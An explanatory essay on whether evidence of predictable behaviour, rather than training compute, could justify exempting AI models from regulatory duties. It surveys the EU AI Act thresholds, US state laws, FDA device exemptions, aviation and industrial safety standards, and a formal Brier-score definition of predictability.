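# Could Predictable Behaviour, Rather Than Size, Exempt an AI Model from Regulation?

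## Exemptions from AI rules and why size is the usual test

AI regulation places duties on the companies that build or use artificial intelligence, such as testing a model before release, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. Few AI laws treat every model alike, and several put their heaviest duties on the largest models, measured mainly by the computation used to train them. A regulator could instead exempt a model from some of those duties once its developer has shown that its behaviour is predictable. Such an exemption is an open question of regulatory design and is not an established legal category.

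### Basic terms

An AI model is a mathematical function fitted to data through training. It computes an output from an input, such as a sentence or an X-ray image. Most of the models at issue are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Some networks have a few thousand parameters and others have hundreds of billions. An AI system is the product built around a model, including the chat window, the filters and any tools the model can operate, and thousands of systems can use the same model.

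The EU's AI Act began as a law about systems and their uses. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes how lawmakers added a parallel regime for general-purpose models when ChatGPT and similar models appeared partway through the legislative process. That regime introduced the compute figures. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*).

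Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the same figure.

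Compute grows with the amount of training data as well as the size of the network, so a small network trained for a long time can use as much as a large one trained briefly. People also count compute differently, so they can honestly report different figures for the same model. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. The EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data) and the generation of artificial training data.

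A threshold is a number at which a rule starts to apply. A tier is a band of models with its own duties, often with a threshold at its lower edge. An exemption releases a model from some or all of the duties of a rule that would otherwise cover it. A developer whose model is below a threshold usually doesn't have to explain anything to the regulator, but a developer seeking an exemption has to meet a test, called an exemption criterion, and may have to prove that the test is met.

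The EU's treatment of open-source models involves all three. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a provider that publishes its model's parameters under a free licence and does not charge for the model need not keep technical documentation for the authorities. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models in the top tier.

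### The size tests now in law

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it exceeds the EU's lower figure of 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's working paper had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, and the final guidelines raised the number tenfold. The figure is only indicative, since a model above it may not be general enough to count and one below it may be. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

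The Commission chose 10^23 because it corresponds roughly to training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The one-billion figure comes from the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its binding articles. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters*, models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if they were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting missing words.

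The upper figure is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and places it in the systemic-risk tier. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The figure is still 10^25 in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

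The Commission can override this presumption in either direction. It can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue in the same notification that its model does not belong in the tier. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the provider, but if it disagrees, they apply from when the model crossed the threshold. These rules have carried penalties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

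American states set the compute threshold ten times higher and add a test of company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is one that has trained such a model or started to. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year must also publish a company-wide safety framework. The figures may change, because a state agency must assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs*.

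New York's RAISE Act takes effect on that same day. The text signed in December 2025, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these, meaning models trained on their outputs. The Paypers' later *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a revenue test like California's, under which developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

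The 10^26 figure appeared earlier in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies also uses compute thresholds. It bars certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and requires notice of others above 10^23.

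Lawmakers chose compute because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it afterwards, and because large training runs cost so much that a high threshold spares small companies and universities. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as the technology advances. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the EU's 10^25 threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models were likely to cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which the Act requires it to do when necessary, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

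### The two ways an exemption can err

A false exemption releases a model that should have stayed under the rule. It exposes the public to harm and tends to go unnoticed, because the developer no longer sends in the reports that would reveal the mistake. An exemption can also be too narrow and leave duties on a model that did not need them. This costs the developer money and takes up the time of a regulator who could be examining something more dangerous.

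A made-up example shows the trade-off between exempting models that should be regulated and regulating harmless ones. Suppose 200 models apply for an exemption and ten of them should be regulated. The test exempts 171 of the 190 harmless models and, by mistake, two of the other ten. Those two mistakes are about 1% of the exempted models but a fifth of the models that should be regulated. Raising the pass mark might cut the mistaken exemptions from two to one but increase the number of harmless models still regulated from 19 to 70. Anyone who writes an acceptable error rate into a rule therefore has to specify which of these rates they mean.

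A size threshold exempts every model below it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that compute rules will always cover some models they shouldn't and miss some they should, and current figures support this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission, advised raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the lower one would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, had 33 models at or above 10^25, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

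A compute threshold can also miss capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. On compute alone, those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. If the Commission followed the advice to raise its threshold, the EU's presumption would not cover them either, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one. Raising a threshold misses more risky models, while lowering it catches more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, a regulator needs a measure that tracks risk more closely than compute does.

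### Predictability as a different test

One possible basis for exemption follows from the EU's own reason for its threshold. The Commission, as quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, explains that the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP are "not yet well enough understood". If lack of understanding is the reason for the duties, then good evidence that people understand a particular model looks like a reason to lift some of those duties, whatever the model's size.

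Predictability here means how well someone can forecast a stated outcome of using a model, such as success or harm, by a stated method. A predictable model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that misreads every handwritten 7 as a 1 is often wrong but entirely predictable, so a user can plan around the error. A predictable model can also be dangerous. Nobody would exempt a model that reliably gives correct instructions for making a poison just because it is predictable. A workable criterion would have to require both that the forecast be good and that the predicted outcome be acceptable.

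Small models are not automatically predictable either. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a fifth of the EU's lower figure, so a rule based only on size would have exempted a model at the point where the jump occurred.

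The size rules described above do not list predictability as a ground for exemption. The closest option is the EU's rebuttal procedure, which lets a provider argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models or poses no systemic risk "for other reasons". Evidence of predictable behaviour might count as one of those reasons, but the Commission's guidance explains only the capabilities argument.

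Whether anyone could produce such evidence depends heavily on the kind of model. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) separates models built for one task, such as scoring loan applications, from generative models built for no particular task. For a single-task model, an evaluator knows what the model is supposed to do, can set bounds on the inputs it will receive, and can expect a second evaluator to get the same result. None of this holds for generative models, because the same model behaves differently with each prompt, each round of fine-tuning and each product built on it. Wang and Barocas conclude that regulators should target uses and their effects, and rely only sparingly on technical properties of models.

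That advice is an argument against compute thresholds, and an equally strong one against certifying a general-purpose model as predictable without qualification. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that one model is predictable within a certified domain, meaning the inputs, users and conditions for which someone has tested or proved how it behaves.

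## Existing exemptions that rest on well-understood behaviour

Regulators outside AI exempt well-understood products from duties, and the EU has written two exemptions for AI that rest on related ideas. None of these exemptions depends on measuring how predictable a neural network is, but drafters can borrow much from them, especially on how to word an exemption criterion and who should apply it.

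### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class II, the middle class, covers devices that need more than general rules, such as those on manufacturing quality, but that the agency understands well enough to write special rules for. Before selling a Class II device, a company normally files a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after the relevant section of the law, and waits for the FDA to find the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

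Since 1998 the FDA has been able to exempt types of Class II device from this step. The legal test is whether a 510(k) is necessary to assure that the device is safe and effective. Four factors guide the answer, and they appear in the FDA's *Procedures for Class II Device Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (1998):

- The device has no significant history of misleading claims or of risks that come from its own design or materials.
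- The characteristics it needs in order to work safely and effectively "are well established".
- Users would readily notice a change that could affect safety or effectiveness before it did harm, for example through routine testing. Failing that, the change would not materially raise the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
- Changes to the device would be unlikely to move it into another class.

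The factor about well-established characteristics is probably the closest thing in existing law to a predictability criterion. It depends on shared knowledge about a type of device, not on a measured error rate. The exemption covers the whole type, so a company cannot earn it for a single product through testing, however thorough.

For AI, the factor about noticing changes is more useful. A device that might go wrong can still meet it if someone would find out in time. The FDA's example is a laboratory reagent, which technicians can check against a known positive sample and a known negative one.

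The FDA decides whether to exempt a type of device, either on its own initiative or in response to a petition. When it receives a petition, it reviews injury reports and recalls for that type of device and consults an expert panel where needed. Under the current rules, described in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the agency must take public comments for 60 days and publish its decision within 120 days of announcing the petition. If it fails to respond within 180 days of receiving a petition, the petition counts as granted. This default favours the applicant, and someone more worried about false exemptions than about delay would reverse it.

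Exemptions also have limits. A device loses its exemption if its maker intends it for a different purpose, or for lay people where earlier versions were for professionals. It also loses it if it works by a fundamentally different technology, such as a laser in place of a blade. Most laboratory tests for diagnosing cancer need review even if their type is exempt. The FDA can also exempt only part of a type. For example, it exempted biofeedback devices only if they were battery-powered, available on prescription, and meant for relaxation training or retraining muscles. Exempt devices must still meet manufacturing quality rules, and the FDA relied partly on those rules when it decided that premarket review was unnecessary.

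In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical scans, tested these factors on neural networks by petitioning the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI. They ranged from triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, to software that detects and diagnoses suspected disease. To qualify, a manufacturer would have needed an existing clearance for a related device. For triage software, the clearance had to be under the same regulation. For the three detection and diagnosis types, a clearance under any one of the three would have been enough. The manufacturer would also have had to monitor the product after sale, disclose information about it and train its users.

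Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the idea. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover not only small modifications but also entirely new products, including ones with novel architectures. The Coalition for Health AI, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, argued that the existing review filters out algorithms that perform badly. The American College of Radiology (ACR) was more accommodating. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*, the college listed conditions for the FDA to impose if it granted the exemption, such as narrower eligibility and a direct view of how exempted devices were performing. The college had seen a version of the proposal before. ACR's *Outgoing Administration Releases RFI on FDA 510(k) Exemptions*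 (2021) describes a government request for comments on exempting several kinds of imaging AI, including software that reads chest X-rays.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before it would have been granted by default. In the decision letter, which Carey quotes at length in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency rejected the premise that a company with one clearance can be trusted with the next product. It had reviewed every device it cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one of those submissions on hold at some point, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results, and many of them came from manufacturers that already had an authorisation. This is unusually direct evidence against exempting a developer based on its track record.

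Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes by looking at the images. The FDA disagreed because the true state of a patient's disease may become clear only after the software's output has contributed to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The petition would also have let manufacturers judge the risk of their own devices and decide what monitoring was proportionate, with no mechanism for the FDA to evaluate each plan.

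The agency instead suggested that manufacturers get their plans for later changes approved in advance. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency also argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption. Many such products still reach the market under premarket review. Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2025.

Outside radiology too, a human reviewer catches a model's errors only if they learn the right answer soon enough. A lender that uses a model to reject loan applicants rarely finds out which of them would have repaid, so a drop in the model's accuracy could go unnoticed for years. A model that copies totals from invoices into a spreadsheet is much easier to check, because a clerk can compare the spreadsheet with the invoices.

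### Narrow tasks under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including uses in hiring, education and policing. A system intended for one such use is normally "high-risk", and its provider must then manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system for human oversight. These duties apply to AI systems and are separate from the compute thresholds for general-purpose models.

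Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. It may improve the result of finished human work, such as the wording of a draft. It may look for patterns in earlier human decisions, such as to flag a teacher whose grading has drifted, as long as it does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents that a person will then assess. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or behaviour,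 remains high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request. If the authority disagrees, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk duties, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them.

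None of the four conditions requires evidence of how the system behaves. They rest on the idea that a mistake in a narrow or preparatory task can't do much damage, which is often true. But suppose a document sorter puts one job application in twenty in the wrong folder, and the recruiter never opens that folder. Whether the sorter materially influences hiring then depends on its error rate, which Article 6(3) does not require anyone to measure.

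In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), Sandra Wachter, a scholar of law and technology at Oxford, criticised the provision as a broad exemption that lets companies decide for themselves whether the strictest rules apply to them. The Commission has since narrowed the exemption somewhat through interpretation, but providers still make the first decision.

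The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow the Article 6(3) exemption. Classification depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. This makes the exemption hard to use for a general-purpose chatbot and much easier to use for a tool with one job.

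The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that, under the draft, having a human involved does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. It also notes that a provider cannot claim the exemption for one component of a larger system if the components together materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission applies this rule to AI agents too, so a company could not split a hiring agent into narrow procedural tasks and exempt each one. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

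The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, kept the Article 6(3) exemption. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that providers must still document their assessments and register exempted systems, though registration now requires less information. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The exemption therefore releases providers from duties that do not yet apply to anyone, and nobody has a record of how well providers classify their own systems or how often authorities overrule them.

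The same amendments narrowed another route into the high-risk category, again based on purpose. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software in a regulated product fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for convenience or efficiency does not, even inside a regulated machine.

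The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026. It has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The Commission can also add conditions to Article 6(3) or modify the existing ones without passing a new law. The EU could start with this power if it wanted to recognise predictable behaviour as a ground for exemption, but the power covers only AI systems, not the general-purpose models underneath them.

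### Models that resemble an assessed model

Providers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models in the systemic-risk tier, the Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets lighter duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a new model could count as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

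A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the chapter's full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has received the report. The company making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the chapter, a company is presumed to have this knowledge of its own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

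Models on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as references without going through the assessment. This is practical, because otherwise there would have been nothing to compare new models with at the start. It also means a company can judge a new model against an old one that nobody assessed under the chapter.

The new model then has to pass three checks against the reference:

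- After working through the possible risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks that are cheap to run, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a small gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
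- The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

The company has to allow a safety margin for measurement error and for what it does not know about the reference model. The version of the chapter at artificialintelligenceact.eu is more specific about the benchmarks, which must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk, but it drops architecture from the list of differences to check. A drafter who copies the rule should keep the more specific benchmark requirement. Dropping architecture is harder to defend, because a new architecture is one of the likelier reasons for two models with equal scores to behave differently.

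A model that passes does not need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk. The company also does not have to give outside researchers free access after release or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly update of the report. The company decides for itself whether the model passes, but must justify the decision in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

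Samwald and colleagues also wrote a simpler exemption, based on comparison with other models. A model is exempt from the chapter's security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Protecting it from theft would achieve little, because a thief could download the more capable model for free.

The "similarly safe" rule sensibly limits which models can serve as references. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, a series of negligible increases in risk could add up to a large one. A model that was excused from parts of the full assessment because it resembled another does not appear to qualify as a reference, so each comparison should lead back to a model with a full assessment or to one from before July 2025.

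The rule's main weakness as a guide to predictability is its heavy reliance on benchmark scores. A lower score is reassuring if the worry is that a model might help someone design a weapon, but much less so if the worry is erratic behaviour, because a weaker model can make more mistakes, and stranger ones, than a stronger model. The chapter lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Under the third check, though, a difference in reliability counts against the new model only if the company knows about it or has reasonable grounds to suspect it, and cheap benchmarks may not reveal the difference.

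Companies have begun to plan for the rule. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template safety framework for developers with a section on similarly safe or safer models.

### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C as the standard for software on board aircraft, a long-established approach that fits neural networks badly. Engineers assign the software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have. Failure of Level A software could contribute to a crash, while failure of Level E software would have no effect on safety. The standard sets no objectives for Level E software, which amounts to an exemption based on consequences.

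For the other levels, developers write down what the software must do and test it against those requirements. At higher levels, they must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Aviation authorities set numerical limits on how often aircraft systems may fail, but DO-178C bases confidence in software on the development process and does not translate its levels into failure rates.

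This approach assumes that the same software, given the same input in the same state, will do the same thing again. Otherwise, a test passed in the laboratory would not be evidence about a flight next year. The approach also assumes that engineers can follow the logic from requirement to code and so know what the software will do in cases they haven't tested.

A trained network can satisfy the first assumption. Once its parameters stop changing, engineers can usually make it give the same output for the same input every time. It fails the second, because engineers can't trace a parameter's value of 0.37, rather than 0.41, to any requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because a network does much the same multiplications and additions for every input. A single photograph of a runway can exercise nearly all of the code and leave engineers knowing almost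 nothing about how the network will handle the next one. A drafter who wrote "repeatable" into an exemption criterion to mean "predictable" would make a serious mistake.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA moves much of the evidence from the code to the data, the training process and the tests of the finished model. The applicant defines an operational design domain, the conditions under which the component is meant to work, such as the weather, lighting and runway types for a landing aid. The applicant must then show that the data cover that domain and that the model performs adequately across it. The guidance covers models that assist or work alongside people, provided their learning ends before approval. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI.

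Working groups at the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have drafted a companion standard, ED-324, known at SAE as ARP6983. It sets out a process for developing aviation products that contain machine learning, based on the same ideas of a defined domain and a model that no longer learns in service.

Neither EASA's proposals nor ED-324 exempts anybody. They replace one body of evidence with another, and the applicant probably does more work than before. A drafter can borrow their operational design domain, which is aviation's version of a certified domain, and their rule that approval covers a frozen model.

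### Classes of AI technology in industrial safety

Makers of industrial machinery face a similar problem with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a controller that stops a press when a hand enters it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, covers AI in such equipment and sorts AI technology into three classes.

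Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards do not fully cover Class II technology, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find other methods to show that it has them. For Class III technology, no known set of methods gives enough assurance. The class depends on the methods available, so size matters only indirectly. A small network that engineers can check thoroughly could fall into a lower class than a large one, and a new verification method could move a technology from Class III to Class II even if the technology stayed the same.

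The report combines these classes with a separate scale for how the equipment uses the AI. At one end, the AI makes decisions within a safety function. At the other, engineers have isolated the AI so that it cannot interfere with the safety function, and it needs no special functional safety measures, whatever its class.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements, and nobody can certify a product against it. The manufacturer or its safety assessor decides which class a technology belongs to. The report's most useful idea for a drafter is Class II, a category missing from a two-way choice between "exempt" and "regulated". It covers technology that the usual rules don't fit but that other evidence can still justify.

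### Unpredictable weapons

All the precedents so far use understanding to relax or adapt a rule, but a lack of understanding can also be grounds for a ban. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

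The argument rests on commanders' existing duty under the laws of war to direct attacks at military targets and to spare civilians. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot judge whether an attack would be lawful, so the weapon is liable to be indiscriminate.

The Red Cross does not treat predictability as enough to make a weapon acceptable. It recommends a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would cover even perfectly predictable ones. For the remaining weapons, it proposes human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. Several of these limits also make prediction easier. It is far easier to predict what a weapon will hit during ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea than during a week in a city.

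The position is a non-binding recommendation. It does not include a measure of sufficient prediction, so governments would have to decide what counts.

### Behaviour, purpose and resemblance

Article 6(3) is a test of purpose. Level E in aviation and the usage scale in TR 5469 are similar, since they are based on what a failure could affect rather than how often failures happen. Such tests take little effort, and a developer can apply them before building anything. They work only when the task limits the damage a failure can do, and a narrow task can matter more than its description suggests.

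The rule on "similarly safe or safer" models is a test of resemblance, as is the ordinary 510(k) process, in which the FDA compares a new device with one already on sale. Comparison saves work, but whatever the assessors missed in the old product carries over to the new one. The Harrison.ai petition asked the FDA to go further and accept, without any check, that different manufacturers' products resembled each other. The FDA's record of holds suggests how often that would have gone wrong.

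The FDA's exemption factors, the Red Cross position and the aviation standards all concern behaviour, but in different ways. The FDA relies on experience with a type of device and on users noticing faults. The Red Cross looks at whether a person can foresee a weapon's effects in a particular attack. DO-178C bases confidence on traceable code, while EASA would base it on data and tests within a defined domain. TR 5469's three classes are related, because they depend on whether engineers have any way to show how a technology will behave.

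Of these, EASA's approach transfers best to a single AI model, since it does not need decades of experience with similar products. The FDA's factor on noticing harmful changes would complement it well, because no set of tests will anticipate everything. Both are vaguely worded, as is the Red Cross position: characteristics must be "well established", a model must perform adequately, effects must be "sufficiently" predicted. An expert agency can apply such phrases case by case, but an exemption that developers apply to themselves needs measurable criteria, starting with the outcome that must be predictable.

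## Deciding what must be predictable and within what task

The drafter of an exemption must first choose which outcome has to be predictable. It could be the model's exact output, whether that output is valid, or whether it leads to harm. For the same model, one of these can be easy to predict and another nearly impossible, so a rule that requires only "predictable behaviour" lets the developer pick the easiest.

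### Output, validity and harm

Suppose a model labels every chest scan "healthy". Anyone can forecast its output, but forecasting when the label will be wrong is as hard as finding out which patients are ill, which was the model's job. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes forecasting AI outcomes as a research field, uses a classifier like this to show that a simple model's errors can be hard to predict even when its output is obvious.

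A company that asks a generative language model for a marketing speech wants wording it could not have predicted, but wants to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid offensive material. These are questions of validity, meaning whether an outcome meets a measurable standard such as correctness, safety or response time.

Harm depends on more than the model. ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, chooses between five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up its advice in large tables, which researchers have trained small neural networks to approximate. A network's advice is valid if it matches the table, but whether the aircraft collide also depends on the pilot, who may respond late or be accelerating the other way, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety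 Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out for a related system. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved the networks would always prevent a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) then analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together, and found that the early prototype's networks were unsafe.

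The public cares about harm, but a developer rarely sees enough of it to measure. So validity is usually the more practical thing to predict, provided the drafter counts the most serious foreseeable harms as invalid outcomes.

### Why "deterministic" is the wrong word for a rule

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be hard to predict. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss pseudorandom number generators, which stretch a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the whole string. Without the seed, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can guess a good generator's next digit noticeably better than chance. Whether the string is predictable therefore depends on what the observer knows and how much computing time they have.

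A random process can be easy to predict on average. A biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time is very likely to give between about 6,900 and 7,100 heads in 10,000 tosses. Similarly, Finzi and colleagues note that an observer who cannot forecast a chaotic system's exact state far ahead can still learn how often different states occur.

The rule should specify whether the forecast concerns single cases or totals. A retailer budgeting for mistaken refunds needs only the total, but a doctor deciding whether to trust an alarm about one patient needs a forecast for that patient.

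### The formal definition

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a limited family can achieve. For a model with no memory of earlier requests, the definition is:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside outwards:

- i is the input or task, s is the AI system and u is the user.
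- V is the validity of the outcome, and v is the value it turns out to have, for example 1 for valid and 0 for invalid.
- p̂ is a predictor. It takes in facts about the input, system and user and gives a probability that the outcome will be valid.
- S is a scoring rule, which turns the gap between that probability and the actual result into a penalty.
- E is the average penalty over the mix of inputs, systems and users that occurs in practice.
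- F_b is the family of permitted predictors, with a budget b that limits resources such as computing power, data or time.
- "min" selects the predictor in that family with the lowest average penalty.

A more general version adds the history of earlier interactions and a time horizon, so it can cover forecasts about next year as well as the next answer.

The scoring rule has to reward honest probabilities. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result. The paper's example is a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads. A predictor that always forecasts 0.7 receives a penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for tails, so its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 averages 0.25, and one that is certain of heads averages 0.30. If the toss is truly random, no predictor can average less than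 0.21, however much computing power it has.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that fails at random. If it fails once in 100 cases, a predictor that always gives a 99% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0, without identifying which case will fail. A rule that sets only a maximum Brier score will therefore partly test whether failures are rare.

### Naming the predictor and its budget

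The score also depends on who is forecasting, what method they use and what information they have. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. A simple formula can forecast one system's failures well using only how winding the road is, and another's using only how foggy it is. Two more require both facts, and a simple formula forecasts the last two poorly even with both. A regulator who looked only at average success would see no difference between the six.

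The paper also reports scores for predicting whether software agents would reach rewards in a virtual arena competition, where a lower score is better. A predictor that always predicted the more common result scored 0.453. One that gave the average success rate of all agents scored 0.248, and one that used each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. A statistical model that used the agent's identity and three facts about the task, such as the size and distance of the reward, scored 0.154. The agents and tasks were the same each time, so whether they met an exemption with a maximum score of 0.16 would have depended on which predictor the rule allowed.

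A predictability rule would be almost meaningless unless it limited the resources the predictor may use. For any deterministic system, some program forecasts every outcome perfectly, even if it is too slow to run or nobody knows how to find it. A usable clause for a hospital alarm might require a predictor to forecast whether the alarm will be right, with a Brier score of at most 0.05 on new cases. The predictor could use no more than ten inputs, train on at most 50,000 past cases, and would have to run on an ordinary hospital computer.

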